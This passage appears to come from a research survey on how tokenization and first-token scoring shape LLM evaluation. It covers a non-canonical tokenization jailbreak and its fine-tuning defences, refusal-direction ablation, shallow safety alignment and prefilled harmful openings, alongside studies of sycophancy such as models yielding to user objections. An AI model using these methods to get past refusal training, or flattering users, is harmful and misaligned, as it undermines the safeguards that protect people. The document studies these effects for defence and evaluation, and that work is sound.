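The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect model, because many texts could follow a prompt. The second is zero if the model gives every continuation its true probability, and the third is zero if the model always writes canonical tokens. The random choice of cut adds nothing, because it carries no information about what comes next. The minimum is therefore $H(X \mid Z)$, the same as in ordinary training.

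Recutting the answer does raise the minimum loss. Suppose the training data splits "cats" into "ca" and "ts" half the time. Even a perfect model can't predict which version comes next, so its loss on that word rises by at least ln 2, or about 0.69. It would also learn to write "ca" and "ts" half the time. In experiments with recut answers, one model wrote 92% of its tokens non-canonically, compared with under 0.1% when the researchers recut only prompts.

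The proof describes the best possible model, not the one that a short period of fine-tuning produces. The table shows Wolf and colleagues' results after 700 training steps. The last three columns show the percentage-point changes on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions).

| Model | What training matched | Attack success, before → after | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
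|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Outputs | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Last prompt token | 32.0% → 1.5% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Last prompt token and answer | 32.0% → 0.5% | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Outputs | 40.0% → 2.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Last prompt token | 40.0% → 3.2% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Last prompt token and answer | 40.0% → 4.0% | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
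| Gemma-3-4B | Outputs | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Last prompt token | 38.5% → 4.0% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Last prompt token and answer | 38.5% → 9.5% | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

Every version made the attack much less effective but lowered accuracy somewhat. The true attack rates are probably lower, because in a sample from an earlier round, only 39 of the 56 answers that the automatic judge marked unsafe were really harmful. Rates were lower throughout with a second judge, but OLMo-2 still showed a large improvement.

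Matching the last prompt token and the answer looks like the best compromise against this attack, but it made OLMo-2 and Gemma more vulnerable to another attack, which appends text to the request. Matching outputs did too. Matching only the last prompt token made both attacks less successful on all three models, but it cut Gemma's mathematics score from 74.5% to about 20%.

Training restored the refusal signal along its original direction, but only when the training data included harmful prompts. In OLMo-2, the old refusal probe was right on 92.1% of attacked requests after training to match outputs, and on 98.4% after training to match the last prompt token. Matching outputs on harmless prompts alone moved the model's representations of recut harmful requests about three quarters of the way towards the canonical ones, but the probe scored only 33.3% and the attack still succeeded 31.5% of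 the time.

These results support part of Geh and colleagues' explanation. Tolerance learned on ordinary prompts did not carry over to refusal, which required its own training examples. But a few hundred steps of fine-tuning stopped most of these attacks, so fixing this weakness may not require moving safety training into pretraining.

The training also helped with real typos, as one would expect if models process unusual tokenizations like misspellings. Adding random typos to harmful requests raised the original OLMo-2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. The two trained models tested stayed at or below 1%, though their training had included no typos.

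However, using more cuts of each prompt didn't make up for having fewer prompts. When Wolf and colleagues matched outputs in Llama-3.2-3B with an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many cuts of each, 20.6% of sampled answers to attacked requests were unsafe, compared with 2.2% when they used the full set of prompts.

### Who can choose the cut

A much simpler defence is for a company to turn incoming tokens back into text and run its own tokenizer on that text, which restores the canonical cut. Geh and colleagues point out that this can lose information, because different tokens sometimes stand for the same string. Gemma 2, for example, has two tokens for the letter "q". The loss matters to developers who need exact control over tokens, but hardly affects ordinary requests, which would have gone through the tokenizer anyway.

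The practical danger of this attack is fairly narrow. Most people can't choose how their text is cut, because chat windows and text-only interfaces use the provider's tokenizer. The attack works only on models that people run themselves and on services that accept raw token numbers. Anyone who runs an open model can also weaken its safety training by fine-tuning it, so unusual cuts give them little extra power.

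### What a fixed preprocessing step hid

The attack is more important as evidence of a limit in safety tests, which normally send text through the tokenizer and so cover only one cut of each request. This is the right cut to test for a chat product, but a model that passes hasn't necessarily learned to refuse a request because of its meaning, since the same meaning under another cut can get a different answer. Because the tokenizer is deterministic, ordinary test results never showed this variation. Researchers can easily check for it by recutting a sample of their prompts. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* recommends recutting as an unusually clean test because it leaves the wording and meaning untouched.

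The tokenizer has also distorted a measure that researchers use specifically to avoid depending on it. When two models have different vocabularies, researchers often compare them in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) quotes eight works that present this or a similar measure as fair across tokenizers, then applies it to untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 256 bytes, such a model needs 8 bits per token, and each token covers one byte, so it scores 8. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, it needs about 14.6 bits per token, but if each token covers four bytes on average, it scores about 3.6. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears far superior, although neither has learned anything. On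 English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

Bits per byte is also a poor guide to a model's ability. Across 85 models trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, it correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks. The strongest correlation was −0.30.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model removes the choice of cut because it has no learned vocabulary. It reads text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values, and an English letter takes one byte. A given string of bytes can be cut in only one way, so the attack has no alternative cuts to use, although typos would still change the input.

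In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared byte-level models with ordinary ones of 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On the CUTE benchmark, their largest byte-level model scored 99.9%, against 80.8% for the ordinary model. The byte-level models also had better bits per byte at equal parameter counts, but the ordinary models did better at equal training compute. Unlike the CUTE scores, the bits-per-byte results depend on the measure that Schaeffer and Koyejo criticise.

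The main drawback of byte-level models is that they are slower, because a typical token covers about four bytes and the model has to process each byte. Some byte-level designs pool bytes into larger chunks inside the model to save time. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that these models are faster but do worse on character tasks than models that work on bytes throughout. Developers also don't have to train a byte-level model from scratch. *Bolmo* (2025) converted an existing token-based model to bytes for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget, with performance close to that of the best token-based models of its time.

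Splitting text into bytes makes the single-token requirement of interpretability methods much harder to satisfy. "Mary" becomes four units, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" at the next position would compare only "M" with "J", and it couldn't distinguish "Mary" from "Mark". A lens that lists the model's vocabulary could show "s" but never "spider". Patching would need names with the same number of letters. Measures that add up the effect over every unit of an answer, such as Sun's next-token patching, would still work, as would labels that group positions by role.

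Bytes do make models easier to compare. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) notes that any two byte-level models share the same set of outputs. Researchers could use one dataset for all of them and would not have to drop a model because it splits numbers differently, as they did with Gemma and Qwen in arithmetic studies.

Early interpretability work suggests that byte-level models form their own word-like units. Wang, Luo and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, often staying on the same position for several letters in a row. These positions appear to hold information about a whole chunk of text, much as the last token of a word split into several tokens does in a model with a tokenizer.

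The researchers then tested whether the model could work with such pieces alone. In 7 of its 28 layers, they replaced the byte vectors in each piece, which was about four bytes long, with their average. The model performed close to normal without retraining, while the same change badly damaged an ordinary model in nearly every range of layers they tried. A separate, smaller model had chosen where the pieces began and ended, so the experiment doesn't show that they exactly matched the units the larger model used.

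Models with built-in chunking show a similar pattern. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, which learns where to divide the text. It places most boundaries at spaces, often separates words even when the spaces are missing, and sometimes keeps a phrase like "such as" together.

If these units prove reliable, researchers could patch or average over them instead of bytes. But they would first have to find the units in each model, and the boundaries could change with context. So far, these studies have looked at how byte-level models form words, not at whether those models refuse or deceive.

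## Multiple-choice letters as a stand-in for answers

A byte-level model takes five steps to write "Paris" but only one to write "B". Benchmarks have long used letters in place of full answers with ordinary models too. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, gives each question four options labelled A to D and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The tester runs the model once, compares the logits of the four letters, and counts the letter with the highest logit as the model's choice. This method, called first-token scoring, needs only one answer token whether the option is a name, a formula or a whole sentence.

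### Scoring answers of different lengths

Without letters, the tester can score each full answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose the question is where a certain writer was born. "Paris" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2. "Buenos Aires" is two tokens, with −2.0 and −0.1. "Paris" wins on the sum but loses on the average per token.

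*Multiple choice normalization*, a guide from the open-source research group EleutherAI, describes two more rules. One divides the sum by the answer's length in bytes. The other subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question (assumed in the table to be −9 for "Paris" and −11 for "Buenos Aires").

| Scoring rule | Paris | Buenos Aires | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.2 | −2.1 | Paris |
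| Average per token | −1.2 | −1.05 | Buenos Aires |
| Average per byte | −0.24 | −0.175 | Buenos Aires |
| Gain from seeing the question | 7.8 | 8.9 | Buenos Aires |

The model is the same in every row, so the ranking depends on the rule. The per-token average also depends on the tokenizer. If another tokenizer split "Paris" in two and the model gave the whole word the same probability, the average for "Paris" would be −0.6 and it would rank first. For that reason, EleutherAI's evaluation software doesn't report the per-token average.

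No scoring rule works for every question. Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens tends to favour short answers, because each extra token lowers the total. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. It proposes specifying in advance how likely each answer length is and adjusting the scores to account for this.

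A right answer can also score lower than a wrong one because it shares its probability with synonyms, such as "computer" and "PC". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) corrected for this by comparing each answer's probability with and without the question. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) found that such corrections made some models less accurate.

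Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing answers that all have the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does this to test whether models can identify the numerical precision they run at. Matching token counts is easy with answers like "16-bit", but requiring it would rule out most questions about people or places.

Letters avoid all these difficulties except one. "D" and " D", with a leading space, are different tokens, and the tester has to decide which to score. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two in 15 models. Scoring the letter together with the space raised accuracy on MMLU in every model, by up to 2.5 percentage points, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the same change raised Qwen's accuracy by over 11%. When the options were labelled with numbers instead, including the space made no difference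 in Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit.

### When the letter and the written answer disagree

First-token scoring suited early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Chat models can answer in writing, but they may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and then the first token isn't an answer letter.

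*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the highest-scoring letter differed from the option chosen in the written reply, in six Llama 2 and Mistral chat models. A trained classifier identified the option in the written reply with 99% accuracy. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma-7B. The table shows results on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%.

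| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

When scored on its first token, Gemma-7B seems to do little better than guessing. It usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Scoring the third token made its choices only slightly more robust.

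The disagreement was worse on sensitive questions. On 414 survey questions about public issues, it reached 66.2% for Llama-2-7B, which refused to answer about half of them. First-token scoring can assign an opinion to a model that would have declined to give one. The same model refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, yet first-token scoring still gave it an accuracy score on them. Even without the refusals, a considerable part of the disagreement remained.

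Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement in five of the six, while showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" mostly increased it. With the sample question, Llama-2-70B's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the single-letter instruction, though its written answers were spread more evenly.

Written answers also changed less than letter choices when the researchers added typos or shuffled the options, except in Mistral-7B, where letter and text rarely disagreed. These are old models, and the larger ones did better, so the disagreement rates probably overstate the problem for current models. Still, the rates show that a tester can't assume the letter and text agree.

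### Removing the options

Reading the letter from a written reply solves this problem, but the model still sees the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where random guessing would score 10%.

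It also got 83% on the revised TruthfulQA, a two-option test of common misconceptions. The revision was meant to make such tricks harder. Its announcement, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, explains that a model could do well on the old version by avoiding options that paraphrased each other.

Chandak and colleagues therefore remove the options. The model writes an answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. To compare this with other methods, they used mathematics problems for which software can verify a written answer. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

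- Matching against a reference answer, with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97.
- A far larger model that judged answers without a reference scored 0.72.
- Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve unaided.
- Comparing the probabilities of the full answers scored 0.07.

Rankings also changed on science and general knowledge questions, where several proprietary chat models rose and some open models, such as R1 Distill Llama 70B, fell considerably. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to discuss.

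The method also excludes questions that make sense only with their options, such as "Which of the following is true?", and questions with several right answers. Removing these cut the datasets by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions.

Letters remain useful for models without chat training. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers should compare small models during training. It found that the probabilities of full answers gave a clearer signal in models with two billion parameters, but letters became increasingly competitive in larger ones.

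In their most striking example, two setups ranked six Norwegian models trained on different text. One setup scored full answers and the other scored letters, and they also differed in how they normalised and combined the results. They ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order. A developer could have chosen the best training text under one setup and found that it came last under the other.

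### Sycophancy and other traits

Matching needs a reference answer, which a question about a model's character often lacks, so many tests of such traits ask the model to choose a lettered option instead. Perez and colleagues used a language model to help produce a common set of these questions in 2022, covering power-seeking, survival instinct and similar tendencies. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used this set and found that some questions had more than two options, contrary to the documentation. A model that always picked the first option would seem to seek power 37.7% of the time, so a score of 45% would be above that baseline, even though it is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

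*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of letters with free text. Five models answered the same 70 sycophancy questions with and without lettered options. The table gives the share of answers that did not simply agree with the user.

| Model | With letters | Free text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
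| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 looks the least sycophantic when models answer with letters, but Opus 4.6 does when they answer in free text, by 15 points. Gringras suggests that seeing the sycophantic option might make models more likely to choose it, but didn't test this. Software read the letters and a language model judged the free text, so some of the gap between formats could also come from a lenient judge. A general advantage for free text can't explain the whole gap, because the same models scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU without options.

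Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a difference in the other direction when they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. Qwen3-4B did so 4.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 35.6% of the time in free text. The free-text questions were a different set, about mathematics and medicine, so the format may not be the cause of the gap.

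Their main finding, that models followed the user more often when the objection named a specific answer, held in both formats. The difference was 48.9 points with letters and 26.8 in free text for Llama-3.1-8B, and 14.1 and 15.1 for Qwen3-4B. But moving the instruction to reply with only a letter from the objection to the original question also changed the results. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often.

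Trait questionnaires raise a related problem, because they restrict the answer and also ask the model to describe itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) asked 25 models to rate statements about their own habits on a five-point scale, then had people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings was 0.09. For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40, and even that is uncertain with 25 models.

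*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs when the questions were specific and came in the same conversation as the behaviour. For sycophancy, though, the link disappeared when the researchers used separate conversations.

### Steering with letters

Letters also enter into attempts to change a model's behaviour. Contrastive activation addition, a common way to steer a model, starts from questions with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. Researchers save the residual stream at each answer's letter and average the differences:

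$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour and $h_i^{-}$ from the other. Adding a multiple of $v$ while the model runs should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting one should weaken it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that free text has no single well-defined token at which to take the difference between $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$.

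In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tuned the method on two-way choices in four models. On new questions of the same kind, steering moved the probability of the intended option by 12.4 points on average. Raj then applied the same settings to free text for three behaviours, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Not steered | Steered to increase it |
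|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering both increased and decreased as intended. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote without stopping, which a one-letter answer can't show. The test had only 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, so the smaller differences may be noise.

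Letters may be more useful for comparing steering methods than for predicting what a steered model will write. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared several ways to compute $v$. The plain average above performed best both on letters and on most of the free-text datasets.

### The case for letters

Letters are easy to score, give reproducible results, and need no grader that could make mistakes. Avoiding a grader matters most for traits, where a language model usually has to judge the text without a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that over 80% of the errors made by the strongest such judges were wrong answers marked as right. Contreras found that on one trait, helpful engagement, models' self-descriptions matched ratings by language-model judges (0.53) much better than ratings by people (0.18), so a researcher who relied only on the judges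 would have thought the questionnaire worked.

Some researchers therefore use letters as a check. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) proposes a new steering method and tests it mainly on free text evaluated by a language-model judge. It then repeats the comparison with lettered questions to show that the results don't depend on the judge alone.

The tokenizer is only part of the reason for the format. Chandak and colleagues recount that Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice tests in 1916 because grading them was quicker and more objective than grading essays. Testers would probably have given language models multiple-choice exams whatever the models' vocabulary. The tokenizer explains the narrower habit of reading the answer from one logit. Testers can drop that habit and still use lettered choices.

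A reproducible measure can also be inaccurate. Contreras's questionnaire gave each model nearly the same profile every time, but those profiles barely predicted how cautious people found the models' replies.

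## Refusals judged by their opening words

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less often when they must answer with a single letter, a format that leaves little room to refuse. When they can write freely, many chat models refuse in the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

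This habit makes refusal unusually convenient to study. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long, but anyone who sees "I cannot" can guess how the rest will go. Researchers therefore need only a predictable first token, whose logit they can measure, even if the whole behaviour doesn't fit in one token.

### Finding the refusal direction

A 2023 forum post, *Refusal mechanisms initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, described a small set of attention heads that made the model refuse harmless requests when the researchers patched them. Adewuyi repeated the work on two Gemma 2 models in *A replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, measuring refusal as the logit of "sorry" minus the logit of "sure". Steering with the heads failed in the smaller model and worked in the larger one only when Adewuyi multiplied their contribution by more than 26. Steering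 with the difference between average activations worked in both.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply. This gives 160 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers and five such positions, and generating full responses for all of them would take a long time.

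The researchers instead scored the candidates by the first token of the reply:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \frac{\sum_{t \in R} p_t}{1 - \sum_{t \in R} p_t}$$

Here $R$ is a small set of tokens that usually begin that model's refusals, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. $R$ often contained only "I". In that case, the score is about 2.9 when "I" has a probability of 0.95 and about −4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01. The score works because these models rarely begin a harmful answer with "I". A model that began "I'd be happy to help" would score as high as one that began "I cannot".

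Removing a direction near the end of the model might also lower this score by stopping the model from writing "I", without changing whether it refuses. Arditi and colleagues therefore excluded directions from the last layers.

They then checked full responses by searching for stock refusal phrases and running a safety classifier. Removing the chosen direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. So although they selected the direction using the first-token score, it affected the whole response.

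*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two later findings that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found many directions that can each control refusal, not just one. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when an attack has stopped it from refusing. A low refusal score therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the harm.

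### Measuring the effect of safety training at each position

Qi and colleagues asked how far into a response safety training changes a model. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer written by another model. At every position in that answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model, using KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

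The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $x$ is the instruction, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. Suppose the safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 at the first position and the base model gives it 0.05. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. If the two models give some token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 at a later position, the divergence at that position is about 0.02.

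For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

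They also showed how much the opening words alone can affect a response, by supplying the first words of a refusal to base models, which had no safety training. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
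| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help, and the base models had already learned this. Safety training can therefore produce a full refusal by changing only the first few words.

Another experiment supports this. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated this but constrained the model's predictions to stay close to the original model's, far more tightly for the first five tokens than for later ones, the rate reached only 4.6%.

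KL divergence is only a rough measure of safety, because it counts every change in wording. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a model to imitate a safer teacher, classified the tokens on which the two models differed most. Only 29.0% were related to safety, though they accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens a base model favoured over its safety-trained version were mostly formatting, punctuation and common words. The remaining divergence late in a response may therefore have little to do with safety. The experiments with supplied openings are stronger evidence than the curve.

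### Why the training stays near the start

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability that the model starts it times the probability that it continues:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If a model starts to answer a harmful request 80% of the time and finishes 90% of the answers it starts, it gives a full answer 72% of the time. If training cuts the rate of starting to 0.1%, ordinary tests would show an almost perfectly safe model, because it would give a full answer less than 0.1% of the time even if it still finished 90% of the answers it started.

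Little in training would change the second number. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that training could penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. After "I cannot", a model already assigns high probability to words such as "help with that". Training corrects each position according to the gap between the model's prediction and the actual token, so the words after the opening need little correction. Bach and colleagues also argue that later positions get a weaker training signal, partly because a late token influences fewer subsequent tokens.

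Neither account means that later positions are hard to train. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses to 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. When tested on responses that had already begun to comply, the original model produced harmful responses in 42.1% to 57.0% of cases, depending on how much harmful text was in place, and the retrained model did so in 2.8% to 4.5%. Retraining only slightly reduced the model's win rate against an older model in a general test of helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The lack of suitable training examples therefore explains much of the problem.

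### What the first token could not show

Scoring refusals by their first token was convenient, and it also made sense for these models because safety training had changed the first few tokens most, and those tokens largely determined what followed. The score therefore reflected how the models behaved, not just the method's bias towards short answers.

However, the score would have looked equally good if the training had changed the whole response. Llama-2-7B-Chat already opened nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so a first-token score would hardly have distinguished it from the retrained version. The two behaved very differently once a response had started badly, but to find this, Qi and colleagues had to measure the model at points it almost never reached on its own.

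The result also doesn't settle how safety works in general. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. Researchers have found localised components for refusal in some model families, but this doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end of training.

### Refusing later in a response

Training on examples of late refusals helps, but only to a limited extent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose responses already contained harmful text of different lengths. In most models, refusals nearly vanished as the text grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals persisted longer than most but also declined. With 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests, while a version trained to refuse in the middle of a response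 refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time. The examples that Qi and colleagues used had at most 100 tokens of harmful text, so such training may not carry over fully to 500.

The models still seemed to detect the harm. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B whether its previous response was harmful, this check caught 95.0% to 99.2% of the same cases. Their own method reinserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and stops the response if those tokens contain a refusal. In most well-aligned models, this restored refusal rates to above 95%. Safety training had taught the models to decide at this marker whether to refuse, so reinserting it lets them decide again.

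A second version skips the text and runs a linear probe on the model's activations at the reinserted marker. It separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, much better than a probe on the last token the model had written. The information is therefore available at the marker, although the probe could partly be detecting harmful subject matter rather than a judgement that the model should stop.

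Even this study used stock phrases to detect refusals. For the original models and those with deeper training, Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for words such as "I cannot", so a model that changed the subject or gave a useless answer would have counted as complying.

Another approach changes the order of the training examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages. To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe responses and calculated how much less likely training had made each token:

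$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{P_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{after}}(y_t)}$$

Here $P_{\text{before}}(y_t)$ and $P_{\text{after}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities the model assigns, before and after safety training, to the token at position $t$, given the request and the earlier part of the response.

This suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, across positions 20 to 100 and three models. A typical unsafe token therefore became about 27 times less likely with standard training and about 8,100 times less likely with staged training.

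Suppression roughly tripled over the whole response and rose by a factor of 2.7 at positions 20 to 100. The effect grew everywhere and didn't shift towards later tokens, so "deeper" may not be the best word for this large increase. One possible reason for the increase is that DPO discourages a model from moving too far from a reference copy, and the staged method replaces that copy after each stage, which lets the model move further overall.

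The behavioural gain was also smaller than one would expect from the suppression figures. On responses that had already begun to comply, the average rate of harmful continuations fell from 45.3% with standard DPO to 22.6%. A model can avoid the exact words of 200 recorded answers and still write a different harmful one.

Li, An and colleagues (*SafeSteer*, 2026) show how the number of positions examined can affect what researchers find. They made a "teacher" by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations, which made it refuse everything. They then trained the original model to match the teacher on only the 50 tokens most tied to refusal, to avoid damaging other abilities. They chose these tokens by comparing the two models' probabilities over the first few positions of a response.

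In Qwen2.5-7B, the leading tokens at one position were words that begin a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Across seven positions, the leading tokens included words that give reasons for refusing, such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

The choice of responses mattered even more. In one test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues picked the tokens from the original model's responses instead of the teacher's. The list filled up with paragraph breaks, and after training on it the model's rate of unsafe responses on one benchmark rose from 1.0% to 75.0%. The rate stayed at 1.0% when the tokens came from the teacher's responses. But seven tokens cover only the start of a sentence, so the longer list doesn't measure how the model behaves hundreds of tokens later.

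### Models that reason before they answer

The first word of a reasoning model's response does not reliably show whether the model will refuse. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Most responses to harmful requests began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. A score that identifies refusals by an opening "I" or "Sorry" would count those refusals as compliance.

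The first token still influenced the rest of the response. Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families by projecting their activations onto refusal directions taken from the chat models. The projections were fairly similar while the models read a harmful request, but at the first token of the response they stayed high in the chat models and dropped in the reasoning models. When the researchers made the response begin with the word "Safety", unsafe responses fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model.

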